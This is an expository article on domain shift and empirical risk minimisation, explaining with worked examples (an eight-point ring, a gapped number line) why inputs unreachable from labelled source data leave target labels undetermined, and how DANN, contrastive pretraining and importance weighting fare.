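# Empirical risk minimisation and unreachable target data under domain shift

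## Background: training on one distribution and being judged on another

Domain shift occurs when a machine-learning model is trained on one kind of data and then has to work on another. Standard guarantees in machine learning assume that the two kinds are the same, but in practice they often differ. A spam filter trained on someone's office mail is likely to misjudge that person's private mail. A fish classifier trained on video of the Mediterranean will probably struggle in the Indian Ocean, where related species look different. Both examples come from *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020).

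More training data removes some of the resulting error, but not all of it. Part of the remaining error arises because some test inputs have no counterpart in training, so a model can do perfectly in training and still give those inputs any label.

### The training objective

In supervised classification, a learner receives inputs with their correct labels and picks a function that assigns a label to every possible input, including those not in the training data. Its *hypothesis class* is the set of functions it can choose from, such as all straight-line boundaries or every function a given neural network can compute. A *loss* assigns a number to each prediction, and the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) chooses the function with the lowest average loss on the training data.

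The *source* is the distribution that supplies the labelled training data, and the *target* is the distribution on which the model is judged. The example used here comes from *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022), where the task is to tell clocks from butterflies. The source consists of labelled sketches, and the target consists of unlabelled photographs.

Training seldom uses each picture just as it stands. *Data augmentation* first makes a random change to the input, such as a crop or a colour shift, and keeps the original label. Write S for the source distribution over inputs, y(x) for the label of x, and A(x′ | x) for the probability that augmentation turns x into x′. The ERM objective of Shen and colleagues is then the expected loss of f(x′) against the label of x:

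L(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x′), y(x)) ], with x drawn from S and x′ drawn from A(· | x).

Without augmentation, x′ is x. The expectation is over the whole source distribution, so L describes training with unlimited source data. With a finite sample, an average over the sample replaces the expectation.

A *minimiser* is any function that reaches the lowest possible value of L, and there may be many. For example, a classifier that labels every cropped and recoloured sketch correctly is a minimiser, regardless of how it labels photographs.

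### Why a well-trained model fails on the target

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) writes target risk as source risk plus a penalty for the change in distribution. Three things can go wrong, and they need different remedies.

The source sample may be too small. The learner then fits chance patterns in the sample, and its predictions are worst on inputs that are rare in the source but common in the target. More source data fixes this.

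The labelling rule may differ between the two domains. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a model on census records from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, then applied it in Maryland. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. They had deliberately left education out of the records. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, so two people with identical records, one in each state, had different chances of having a job. A new model trained on West Virginia records that included education reached 70% accuracy in Maryland. More West Virginia records without education would not have helped, because the existing ones were already enough to determine a labelling rule, and that rule was wrong for Maryland.

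Finally, the target may contain inputs for which the objective has no term. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues trained a random forest only on people aged up to 25 and tested it on the general population, where it scored 66%. A model refitted on people of all ages scored 73%. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that split the records on thresholds. With nobody over 25 in the training data, no tree has an age threshold above 25, so a sixty-year-old gets whatever label the same record would get at twenty-five.

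They also tried a milder version, in which young people were over-represented but some older people were included. Reweighting the existing records so that older people counted for more was enough to raise accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. The two experiments start from different training sets, so the 73% and the 80% are not directly comparable. Reweighting was possible only in the milder experiment, because it multiplies the loss on each record by a number, and the other training set had no records of older people.

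Cai and colleagues put rare and absent inputs into a single term of their decomposition, which is sensible for diagnosis because a model can do badly on either. In theory the two differ, because a large enough sample will contain many records from a group that makes up one record in a million, but none from a group with probability zero.

Zhao's list of reasons has a different third item, the shortcut, which is a feature (such as the background of a picture) that predicts the label in the source but not in the target. For a flexible learner with unlimited data, this mostly reduces to the cases above. If the source contains some pictures for which the shortcut predicts the wrong label, misclassifying them increases the loss, so a minimiser will classify them correctly. Otherwise, the training data lacks the pictures that would expose the shortcut.

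### Reachable and unreachable inputs

When the inputs are finite in number, the objective is a plain double sum:

L(f) = Σ S(x) · A(x′ | x) · ℓ(f(x′), y(x)), over all pairs x, x′.

The value f(x′) enters the objective only through terms with the factor S(x) · A(x′ | x). If, for some x′, this factor is zero for every x, then the objective does not depend on f(x′).

The *reachable set* is the set of all inputs that augmentation of some labelled source input produces with positive probability. A crop of a pencil sketch is a smaller pencil sketch, and a colour shift gives a tinted one; both are reachable. If no such change ever turns a sketch into a photograph, every photograph is unreachable. The *unreachable mass* is the share of the target distribution that lies outside the reachable set. For a target made up only of photographs it is 1. For a mixed album with three photographs to every sketch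 it is 0.75. (With continuous inputs every single picture has probability zero, and the same definitions apply to sets of pictures.)

Target data is reachable only if augmentation can get to it from the labelled data. Augmentation may well turn a photograph into something like a sketch, by dropping the colours and cropping to an outline, but that does not make the photograph reachable when the labelled data consists of sketches.

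A reachable input can still get the wrong label. Shen and colleagues discuss crops that keep only 8% of an image, and at that size a piece of a clock and a piece of a butterfly might be the same curved line. The training data then contain one x′ with two labels, and under the 0-or-1 loss a flexible minimiser predicts the more frequent label. Unless there is a tie, the data still favour one label for a reachable input.

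An input is *underdetermined* if different minimisers of the same objective give it different labels. For example, one minimiser might label a photograph a clock and another label it a butterfly, though both classify every sketch correctly. Unreachable inputs are underdetermined whenever the hypothesis class is flexible enough to change their labels without making its predictions elsewhere worse. With a more rigid class, an input can be unreachable without being underdetermined. In learning theory, the disagreement region is the set of inputs to which functions that fit the source give different labels.

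Suppose the unreachable mass is u, the function class contains every function, and the minimisers label all reachable target inputs correctly. Then a minimiser's target error can be as low as 0 or as high as u. A minimiser that guessed evenly among r labels on the unreachable part would have an expected error of u(1 − 1/r), which is 0.375 for the mixed album with two labels. Shen and colleagues prove that minimisers with substantial target error exist even where a different training method labels every target input correctly, and eight inputs are enough to build such a case.

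Zhao gives a short proof that no learner, ERM or otherwise, can avoid this problem using source data alone. The proof uses a set of inputs that has probability zero in the source and positive probability in the target, and assumes nothing about the set's labels. Two target problems can then agree everywhere else and have opposite labels on this set. The source data are identical in both, so the learner outputs the same function for both, however large the source sample. With two classes, its label for each input in the set is wrong in exactly one of the two problems. Its errors on the set therefore add up to the set's target probability, so in at least one problem its error is at least half that probability.

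### Covariate shift and subpopulation shift

*Covariate shift*, an older term from statistics, is a change in how often inputs occur while the correct label for each input stays the same. Because the labelling rule is stable, it may seem that what the learner worked out on the source should carry over to the target.

In many applications, assuming covariate shift works, but only alongside a second assumption. *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026) describes firms that collect answers from whoever is accessible, perhaps an online panel or a cohort of early adopters, and want to draw conclusions about a whole market. Besides covariate shift, the method assumes strict overlap: the ratio of an input's target frequency to its source frequency has an upper limit, so every region of the market appears in the sample. That ratio is the weight that corrects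 for the skewed sample, and it does not exist where the source frequency is zero and the target frequency is not.

Shen and colleagues remark that the covariate shift condition is trivially true when source and target share no inputs, since there is no input on which their labelling rules could disagree. Chen and Xia (2026) make this rigorous in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. A distribution determines its conditional label probabilities only up to sets of inputs to which it gives probability zero. For example, the rule for sketches could label every photographed clock a butterfly without changing any probability concerning sketches. Any average of the source rule over target inputs is therefore arbitrary to the extent that those inputs have probability zero under the source.

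The contrast between a changed rule and missing inputs therefore makes sense only where the two domains overlap. Sketches, for example, don't determine a rule for photographs, so there is no rule against which to compare the one that photographs follow. Cai and colleagues measure a change of rule only over inputs common to both domains. Chen and Xia instead pair target inputs with source inputs, mostly nearby ones, and compare the labels across each pair. This gives a well-defined number even without overlap, but how meaningful it is depends on whether distance between inputs is relevant to the task.

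The best classifier for the source can fail on the target even when every target point lies right beside a source point. Redko and colleagues retell an example by Ben-David and co-authors in which the inputs are points between 0 and 1, spaced a tiny distance ξ apart. The odd-numbered points form the source and all have label 0, while the even-numbered points form the target and all have label 1. No point belongs to both, so covariate shift holds. The learner may choose any cut on the line, with label 1 to the left of it and 0 to the right. The best cut for the source lies at the far left, and its error on the target is at least 1 − ξ.

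*Subpopulation shift* describes the change in terms of groups. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write source and target as mixtures of the same groups in different proportions. A group might be all pictures of one class against one kind of background. If every group appears in the source, the problem is too little data on the small groups. In the extreme case, which they call attribute generalization, an attribute is absent from training but present at test time. This happens in three of the twelve datasets in their benchmark. Augmentation may produce members of a missing group from those of another, so a missing group is not necessarily unreachable, but this has to be checked case by case.

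### What could settle the missing labels

Since labelled source data cannot decide the matter, something else has to.

Unlabelled target data are the easiest addition to obtain, and they can help a lot by showing where the target lies. Redko and colleagues report a theorem whose simplest version has three points on a line, at −1, 0 and 1, with labels 1, 0 and 1. The source covers all three equally, while the target covers only the middle point and one of the ends. A learner restricted to a single cut cannot get all three right, so the best cut depends on which end the target includes. A few unlabelled target inputs reveal which end that is, but no amount of labelled source data does. In this example, however, every target input has a label in the source, and the difficulty arises because the learner is restricted to a single cut. Unlabelled photographs can show which of them resemble one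 another, but not which are of clocks. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) states more generally that transfer from labelled source and unlabelled target data is impossible unless one assumes some similarity between the two distributions.

Choosing a smaller hypothesis class is another kind of assumption. If the true relation is a straight line, two exact measurements anywhere determine it everywhere, including in unsampled regions. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) contrasts parametric and nonparametric methods on this point. In a parametric model, which has a fixed formula and a few unknown numbers, all source samples can be informative about the target. Nonparametric methods estimate each value from its neighbours, so they learn little or nothing from the source when it does not overlap with the target.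 If the true relation is not a straight line, extrapolating from a linear model gives an equally definite answer, but a wrong one.

Better augmentations enlarge the reachable set. For example, an augmentation that turned sketches into plausible photographs would add labelled photographs to the training objective. Someone has to know that the augmentation preserves the labels, and that knowledge comes from outside the data.

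The most direct addition is a few target labels. Redko and colleagues discuss a mixed objective that gives weight α to the error on labelled target data and 1 − α to the error on source data. When α is above zero, each labelled target input contributes its own term to the objective. The number of labels needed depends heavily on the function class. If the class contains only the constant functions 0 and 1, and one of them is correct, a single labelled target input is enough. If the class contains every function, that label determines the answer at one input and does not constrain the other unreachable inputs.

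## An eight-point example worked by hand

In Proposition 3 of their paper, Shen and colleagues build an example with eight inputs, small enough to work out every probability by hand. A minimiser of the ERM objective can mislabel a third of the target data in this example, while another method makes no mistakes.

The eight-point example builds on a smaller one with four points, a sketch and a photograph each of a clock and a butterfly. Augmentation sometimes turns a sketch directly into a photograph, more often one of the same class than one of the other class. Both photographs are therefore reachable, and ERM labels them correctly. An example can separate the methods only if some target inputs are more than one augmentation away from the labelled data.

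### The ring

The inputs are numbered 1 to 8. The odd numbers form one class and the even numbers the other. The pairs {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} and {7,8} form a ring in that order, so {1,2} is next to {3,4} and {7,8} and opposite {5,6}. The pairs are like four styles of picture, each with one clock and one butterfly. The source distribution puts probability 1/2 on each point in {1,2}, and the target distribution puts probability 1/6 on each of the other six points.

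Shen and colleagues leave the augmentation probabilities as symbols. They require that an input be likelier to stay as it is than to change only its class or only its pair, and that either of those changes be likelier than both at once. The following values meet these conditions:

- The input stays as it is with probability 0.4.
- It moves to the same class in a neighbouring pair with probability 0.2 for each of the two neighbours.
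- It moves to the other class in its own pair with probability 0.1.
- It moves to the other class in a neighbouring pair with probability 0.05 for each neighbour.

These probabilities add up to 1, so augmentation never moves a point to the opposite pair. It changes the class with probability 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.2.

### What the ERM objective determines

Only points 1 and 2 have labels, so only their augmentations enter the objective. The reachable set is {1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8}, because augmentation can turn either point into any of these. Points 5 and 6 lie outside it, so the unreachable mass is 2/6 = 1/3.

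Shen and colleagues use the squared loss. Let p be the score that a function gives to the label "odd" at some point x′, with 1 − p for "even". Up to a constant factor, the part of the objective that depends on p is

A(x′ | 1) · (1 − p)² + A(x′ | 2) · p².

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = A(x′ | 1) / (A(x′ | 1) + A(x′ | 2)), the share of augmented copies at x′ that came from point 1.

| Point x′ | Probability from 1 | Probability from 2 | Best score for "odd" |
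|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | any |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | any |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

So every minimiser labels the six reachable points correctly, including four of the six target points. The 0-or-1 loss leads to the same labels. With the 0-or-1 loss, the lowest possible training loss is 0.2 rather than 0, because one augmented copy in five has changed class but kept its old label.

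At points 5 and 6 the formula gives 0/0, so any score minimises the training loss. Of the four ways to label the two points, one gets both right and has a target error of 0, two get one right and have an error of 1/6, and one swaps the labels and has an error of 1/3. The training loss is the same in all four cases. Shen and colleagues' bad minimiser is the swap. The proposition shows only that such a minimiser exists. Whether training would end there depends on the learner's inductive bias.

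### No augmentation, and augmentation applied twice

Without augmentation, only points 1 and 2 have terms in the objective. The six target points are therefore unconstrained and can be labelled in 2⁶ = 64 ways. The worst labelling gets all six wrong, giving a target error of 1.

We now apply the augmentation twice in a row, still keeping the original label. Point 1 can reach point 5 through pair {3,4} or pair {7,8}. Adding up the routes, the probability of arriving at 5 is 0.085 from 1 and 0.04 from 2. Every point is now reachable, and the correct label has the larger share at every point, so the worst error among minimisers is 0.

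The margin is smaller, though. With these probabilities, each application changes the class one time in five, whichever pair the copy lands in. After t applications the label is still correct with probability (1 + 0.6ᵗ)/2, which is 0.8 for one application, 0.68 for two and 0.608 for three. With unlimited data any share above one half is enough, but in a finite sample the majority label can be wrong. If three augmented copies land on a point, this happens about 10% of the time after one application and 24% after two. Also, only about one in sixteen copies reaches point 5.

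Labels get noisier on a larger ring. With ten pairs, augmentation must be applied five times to reach the far side, and by then only 54% of the labels are correct. Stronger augmentation therefore reaches more inputs but makes the labels noisier. Augmentation must also preserve the class more often than it changes it. On a ring with some edges swapped, so that augmentation tends to land in the wrong class, ERM would learn wrong labels for points that augmentation does reach.

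### The range of errors in general

The argument for points 5 and 6 also shows why the worst error reaches the whole unreachable mass u when the learner may choose any function. Giving any minimiser the wrong label on every unreachable input leaves its training loss unchanged. The new function is therefore also a minimiser, and it errs on all of u.

With two classes, labelling the unreachable inputs at random mislabels a share u/2 of the target on average, which is 1/6 on the ring. If the minimisers also mislabel a share e of the target within the reachable set, all these figures increase by e.

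When there are many unreachable inputs, few random labellings have an error near 0 or near u. For n equally likely unreachable inputs, the standard deviation of the error is u/(2√n). On the ring n is 2, and one labelling in four is the worst possible. With a million inputs, nearly every random labelling has an error very close to u/2. A trained model, however, doesn't label each input independently. It tends to give similar inputs the same label, so it can easily get a whole block of them right or wrong together, which makes an error near 0 or near u much more plausible.

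A smaller hypothesis class would remove the learner's freedom on the ring. If the learner may only choose functions that treat all odd points alike and all even points alike, the labels at 1 and 2 determine the labels at 5 and 6.

### Why indistinguishable features don't help

Unlike ERM, a *domain-adversarial neural network* (DANN) uses unlabelled target data. It has an encoder φ, which turns each input into a list of numbers called features, and two classifiers that work on those features. One classifier, h, predicts the class, and the other, h_dom, predicts whether the input came from the source or the target. The encoder is trained to make the class easy to predict and the domain hard to predict. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes the training as a game between two networks, in which the encoder is trained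 to make the domain classifier fail.

In Shen and colleagues' version the encoder and the class head minimise

E_source[ ℓ(h(φ(x′)), y(x)) ] − λ · E_all[ ℓ(h_dom(φ(x′)), d(x)) ],

while the domain classifier maximises the same quantity. Here d(x) is the domain of the original input x, λ is a positive weight, and the second average runs over unlabelled inputs from both domains. On the ring, all eight points are equally likely in that second average, so a quarter of the inputs come from the source.

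The first term is the ERM objective, which leaves points 5 and 6 free, but the second term restricts them. The share of augmented copies that came from the source is 1/2 at points 1 and 2, 1/4 at points 3, 4, 7 and 8, and 0 at points 5 and 6. To hide the domain completely, the encoder must group the points so that each group shares one feature value and has a source share of exactly 1/4. Points 3, 4, 7 and 8 already have that share and can join any group. The share at points 1 and 2 is too high, so each must be grouped with point 5 or 6 to lower it. Points 1 and 2 also need different features so that the head can tell the classes apart. One of points 5 and 6 must therefore join point 1, and the other must join point 2.

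This rules out giving 5 and 6 the same label. Either 5 joins 1 and all labels are correct, or 6 joins 1 and the labels of 5 and 6 are both wrong. Shen and colleagues' bad encoder does the latter, sending {1, 3, 6, 7} to one feature value and {2, 4, 5, 8} to another. The domain classifier does best against it by always predicting "one quarter source, three quarters target", which gives a squared loss of 3/8. The correct encoder gives the same loss. DANN's minimisers on the ring thus have a target error of either 0 or 1/3, and the objective does not favour one over the other.

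Without augmentation, each source point must, by the same reasoning, share its features with exactly three target points. This cuts the 64 labellings to 20, but those 20 include the one that gets every target point wrong.

Zhao and colleagues give a continuous example of that total swap. The source is uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 in the right half. The target is uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the left half. An encoder that adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs makes both distributions uniform between 0 and 1. The labels are now opposite at every point, so for any head the source and target errors add up to 1, and a head with no source error is wrong on the whole target. If the encoder also reflected the target within that interval, the distributions would still match and one head could classify both without error.

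*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) shows that such failures can occur even with a very simple encoder. The inputs are points in a square divided into four quadrants. The source covers the upper left and lower right quadrants, the target covers the other two, and the label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. The encoder can keep only one of the two coordinates. Whichever it keeps, the source and target features have the same distribution, and a single threshold separates the source classes perfectly. If it keeps the vertical coordinate, the target error is 0. If it keeps the horizontal one, the target error is 1, because points on the left have label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target. A perfect domain-invariant encoder therefore exists, but the learner has no way to identify it.

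*Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) includes a lemma that the best head for the source is also the best for the target if the features have the same distribution in both domains and each feature value has the same label probabilities in both. The bad encoder on the ring meets the first condition but not the second. The feature value it gives to point 1 belongs only to odd points in the source, but in the target it belongs to points 3, 6 and 7, and 6 is even. DANN's domain term measures only the first condition, and checking the second requires target labels.

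The extent of this freedom depends on what the encoder can do. An appendix to *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) considers very flexible encoders and domains with no inputs in common. The encoder can then divide the target in any way that yields the right proportions, so the guarantee on target accuracy is no better than the accuracy under the worst such division.

### Contrastive pretraining

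DANN's domain term uses the unlabelled data only to find what fraction of the data arriving at each point came from the source. It ignores which target points augment into which others, which is what distinguishes point 5 from point 6 on the ring. Point 5 becomes point 3 with probability 0.2 and point 4 with probability 0.05, and these probabilities are swapped for point 6.

*Contrastive pretraining* uses these links. It draws an unlabelled input and augments it twice, independently, to get a *positive pair*. A *negative pair* consists of augmentations of two independently drawn inputs. The encoder learns to give the two members of a positive pair similar features and those of a negative pair dissimilar ones. A classifier, usually linear, then learns the classes from the features of the labelled source inputs.

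The analysis rests on a particular loss that HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*:

L(φ) = −2 · E[ φ(x) · φ(x⁺) ] + E[ (φ(x) · φ(x⁻))² ],

where x and x⁺ form a positive pair, x and x⁻ form a negative pair, and the dot stands for the inner product. The first term rewards features that point the same way in a positive pair. The second pushes the features of unrelated inputs towards being perpendicular, which stops the encoder from giving every input the same features. HaoChen and colleagues chose this form because its minimisers have an exact description. In their experiments it performed about as well as SimCLR, a standard contrastive method.

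We can find the minimisers on the ring using the 8 × 8 matrix M of augmentation probabilities, with A(x′ | x) in row x and column x′. A positive pair consists of two augmentations of the same starting point. Because M is symmetric and all eight points are equally likely, the probability of the positive pair (x, x⁺) is the corresponding entry of M², divided by 8. HaoChen and colleagues show that, up to a constant, the loss is the squared distance between a scaled matrix of pair probabilities, which here is M², and the matrix of inner products between the features. If the features have k coordinates, the best approximation uses the k eigenvectors of M² with the largest eigenvalues.

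Numbers assigned to the points form an eigenvector of M if replacing each number with its expected value after one augmentation multiplies them all by the same factor, which is the eigenvalue. The class pattern assigns +1 to the odd points and −1 to the even points. Starting from point 1, the expected value is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.6. It is also 0.6 from the other odd points and −0.6 from the even points, so the class pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.6. The full list follows.

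| Eigenvalue of M | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 1 | The same number at every point |
| 0.6 | Class: + at odd points, − at even points |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Position on the ring: + at one pair, − at the opposite pair, 0 elsewhere |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | Position combined with class, such as + at 1 and 6, − at 2 and 5 |
| 0 and 0 | Signs that alternate from pair to pair, with and without class |

M² has the same eigenvectors, with these eigenvalues squared, so their order stays the same. The class pattern comes second, even though pretraining used no labels, because augmentation changes class less often than it changes position. An input and its augmented copy have the same label 80% of the time under the correct labelling and 65% of the time under the swapped labelling, which exchanges 5 and 6. Unlabelled data are enough to measure this difference, but the ERM objective does not use it.

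Shen and colleagues use three features: the constant, the class and one position pattern, each scaled by its eigenvalue. The two position patterns tie for third place, so the encoder may use either or a mixture. The table uses the one that separates {1,2} from {5,6}. Rotating all the features together would change neither the loss nor the result.

| Point | Constant | Class | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
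| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.71 |
| 3 and 7 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 and 8 | 1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.71 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.6 | −0.71 |

The linear classifier learns from the first two rows to score odd points +1 and even points −1, with a small penalty on the size of its weights. Points 1 and 2 differ only in the class feature. Weight on either of the other features would increase the penalty without helping to separate the two points, so the classifier puts all its weight on class. It then gives a positive score to all four odd points and a negative score to all four even points, so the target error is 0. The features still show position, along a different coordinate from class, so source and target remain distinguishable, although DANN requires them not to be.

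The weight penalty is needed because the weights −2, 1.67 and 2.83 also fit points 1 and 2 exactly, but label every target point as even. Pretraining leaves the linear classifier with fewer wrong solutions, and a preference for small weights has to exclude the rest.

Contrastive pretraining also receives unlabelled inputs from the target, which ERM does not. Comparing it with DANN is fairer, since both methods receive the same data.

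This method is closely related to applying the augmentation twice. If the encoder keeps all eight features, the classifier's score at a point is proportional to the probability of getting from that point to 1 in two augmentations, minus the probability of getting to 2. At point 5 these probabilities are 0.085 and 0.04, the same as for ERM with the doubled augmentation. *Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to longer random walks by modifying the linear classifier so that it approximately compares how likely a walk of t steps is to end in each source class. Increasing t reduces the error only until the walk's end point no longer depends much on where it began.

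### When the class pattern drops out

Contrastive pretraining doesn't succeed on every ring. Suppose the probability of staying is still 0.4 and the probability of changing both pair and class is still 0.05 for each neighbour, but the probability of moving to the same class in each neighbouring pair falls to 0.15 and that of changing class within the pair rises to 0.2. These values still meet Shen and colleagues' basic conditions, but the largest eigenvalues are now 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and the class pattern ranks fourth, behind both position patterns.

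With three features, points 1 and 2 then look identical and no classifier can separate them, so the method fails even on the source. ERM with a single augmentation still labels all six reachable points correctly, with shares of 2/3 at the source points and 3/4 at the reachable target points. Adding a fourth feature restores the class pattern, and the method then labels all eight points correctly.

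The class eigenvalue exceeds the position eigenvalues by 2(α′ − β′ − γ′), where α′ is the probability of moving to the same class in a given neighbouring pair, β′ is the probability of changing class within the pair, and γ′ is the probability of changing both pair and class. Class therefore comes ahead of position exactly when α′ is greater than β′ + γ′. This holds on the original ring, where α′ is 0.2 and β′ + γ′ is 0.15, but not on the altered one, where α′ is 0.15 and β′ + γ′ is 0.25.

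Shen and colleagues state a condition of the same form for the probabilities of positive pairs, but their appendix contains an error here. Their printed matrix gives zero weight to pairs two steps apart, such as (1,5). By their own definition, such pairs have positive weight, since point 3 can augment into both 1 and 5. With the original probabilities, the class pattern would come fourth under the printed matrix, but it comes second under the matrix that follows from the definition. Proposition 3 still holds because the original ring is an example that meets its requirements.

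A longer ring also needs more features. With ten pairs and the original probabilities, five patterns of position, including the constant, rank ahead of class, so the encoder needs six features. This fits the more general theory in HaoChen and colleagues' 2021 paper, in which data with more separate clusters need more features. However, that theory assumes that augmentations almost never change the class, and on the ring one in five does.

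The ring is also unusually symmetric. Its eigenvectors are easy to write down only because every pair has the same links as every other. HaoChen and colleagues (2022) object that Shen and colleagues' technique needs a strong symmetry that real data probably lack. Their own theorem doesn't need it. It mainly requires each target class to have clearly stronger links to the same class in the source than to any other source class, and a factor of eight is enough. The ring works despite falling well short of that factor, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

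Every version needs a path. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) bases its guarantees on the assumption that augmentations connect all the members of a class. The altered ring shows that this is not enough by itself, since its odd points are connected too. But if augmentation never led into or out of the pair {5,6}, swapping the names 5 and 6 would leave every augmentation probability unchanged, so the unlabelled data would give no basis for linking 5 to point 1 rather than to point 2. HaoChen and colleagues likewise observe that no linear classifier trained on the source can be accurate on any part of the target that is cut off from everything else.

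## A gap in the training inputs under covariate shift

On the eight-point ring, a class of functions that treated all odd points alike would have determined the labels that ERM left undetermined. The same effect is simpler to show on a number line, because one can move the gap in the training data.

Let the inputs be numbers from 0 to 1, where the correct label is 1 for inputs of 0.5 or more and 0 for inputs below 0.5. The target is uniform over the whole interval, and the source is uniform over the interval except for a gap of width 0.2. The labelling rule is the same in both, so this is covariate shift. Training uses no augmentation, so the unreachable inputs are those in the gap, and the unreachable mass is 0.2 wherever the gap lies.

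### Two gaps and two classes of functions

If the gap lies between 0.7 and 0.9, a learner that may choose any function can label it 0 throughout without any loss on the source. The correct label there is 1, so this minimiser errs on 0.2 of the target. A learner restricted to *threshold rules* picks a cut t and assigns label 1 to every input from t upward. The source labels change from 0 to 1 at 0.5, well away from the gap, so with unlimited source data t = 0.5 is the only cut without source errors. This cut also labels the gap correctly, so its target error is 0.

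If the gap instead lies between 0.4 and 0.6, every cut from 0.4 to 0.6 fits the source perfectly. Some of these cuts give an input in the gap label 1 and others give it label 0, but no single cut mislabels the whole gap. A cut at 0.4 mislabels the inputs from 0.4 to 0.5, and a cut at 0.6 mislabels those from 0.5 to 0.6. Both have a target error of 0.1, the largest of any cut that fits the source.

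The *disagreement region* makes this comparison exact. For a hypothesis class H, let V be the set of functions in H that reach the lowest source loss possible within H. The disagreement region is then

{ x : f(x) ≠ g(x) for some f and g in V }.

| Gap | Hypothesis class | Disagreement region, as a share of the target | Worst target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.9 | All functions | 0.2 | 0.2 |
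| 0.7 to 0.9 | Threshold rules | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | All functions | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Threshold rules | 0.2 | 0.1 |

An input is underdetermined exactly when it lies in the disagreement region, which depends on the hypothesis class. Whether it is unreachable depends only on the source and the augmentation. If the class contains the true rule, that rule is itself a minimiser. Any minimiser that errs on an input disagrees with the true rule there, so all its errors lie in the disagreement region.

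For classes of intermediate size, whether the label in the gap from 0.7 to 0.9 is determined depends on how many times the label may change between inputs 0 and 1. One change has to happen at 0.5, and dropping to 0 inside the gap and returning to 1 would take two more. If the class allows at most two changes, the gap must therefore have label 1. If it allows three, the gap can have label 0, and the worst error is again 0.2.

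A hypothesis class can also determine a label incorrectly. If the correct label between 0.7 and 0.9 were 0, the threshold learner would still fit the source data perfectly, but it would predict 1 in the gap and misclassify 20% of the target. No check on the source data would detect this error.

With the gap from 0.4 to 0.6, a learner that doesn't know the true cut minimises its worst-case error by choosing 0.5. Its error is then at most 0.1, whereas a cut at 0.4 could have an error of 0.2. But the source loss is no lower at 0.5 than elsewhere in the gap, so the cut a training method finds depends on its inductive bias. More source data can't narrow the range of possible cuts below 0.2, the width of the gap. If the gap ran from 0.7 to 0.9 instead, the uncertain range would lie around 0.5 and shrink as the number of labelled examples n grew, with an average width of about 1.6/n.

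Smoothness can have a similar effect when the task is to predict a number rather than a label. In *Into the Danger Zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) study holomorphic functions. Roughly speaking, a power series describes such a function around every point, so its values in a small region determine it everywhere. The training inputs come from a box with sides from −1 to 1, and the test inputs from a larger box. For sufficiently smooth functions and noise-free data, the largest test error shrinks to zero as a power of the number of training examples, even if every test input lies outside the training box. This holds for polynomials and suitable neural networks. A larger test box requires a smoother function.

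### Importance weighting

Importance weighting is the standard correction for covariate shift. It multiplies the loss on each source example by the ratio of the input's target density to its source density. Write p_S and p_T for the two densities. The target error of f is

∫ p_T(x) · ℓ(f(x), y(x)) dx = ∫ p_S(x) · w(x) · ℓ(f(x), y(x)) dx, with w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x).

The right-hand side is an average over source inputs, so a learner can estimate it from source labels and minimise it. But the two sides are equal only if p_S is positive wherever p_T is. In the gap, w(x) would be 1/0, and the average over source inputs leaves the gap out. Outside the gap, the source density is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so every weight is 0.8. Multiplying the whole loss by 0.8 doesn't change which functions minimise it, so importance weighting has the same minimisers as ERM in this example.

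If the source puts a small probability q in the gap, the weights there are 0.2/q, which is 200 for q = 0.001. A sample of 1,000 source examples then contains one from the gap on average, but with probability 0.37 it contains none, and the learner is no better off than before. If it contains one, that example represents a fifth of the target, and if it contains two, the gap is weighted as two fifths of the target. The estimate is right on average, but its variance grows in proportion to 1/q.

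Even when the weights are finite, they often make no difference. If some function in the class has zero source error, its weighted loss is also zero, so with unlimited data any positive weights leave the minimisers unchanged. Weighting matters when the sample is small, as in the census experiment with few older people, or when no function in the class fits the whole source without error.

### The weight ratio and the number of labels

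Ben-David, Shalev-Shwartz and Urner asked in *Domain adaptation* (2012) whether a larger source sample can take the place of a target sample. They measured the mismatch between the distributions by the *weight ratio*. For an error level ε, the weight ratio ρ(ε) is the lowest value of

(source probability of E) / (target probability of E)

over all sets of inputs E with target probability at least ε. It is never above 1, because E can be the set of all inputs. A low value means that some sizeable part of the target is rare in the source. If the source puts probability 0.001 into the gap, the ratio for any ε up to 0.2 is 0.001/0.2 = 0.005.

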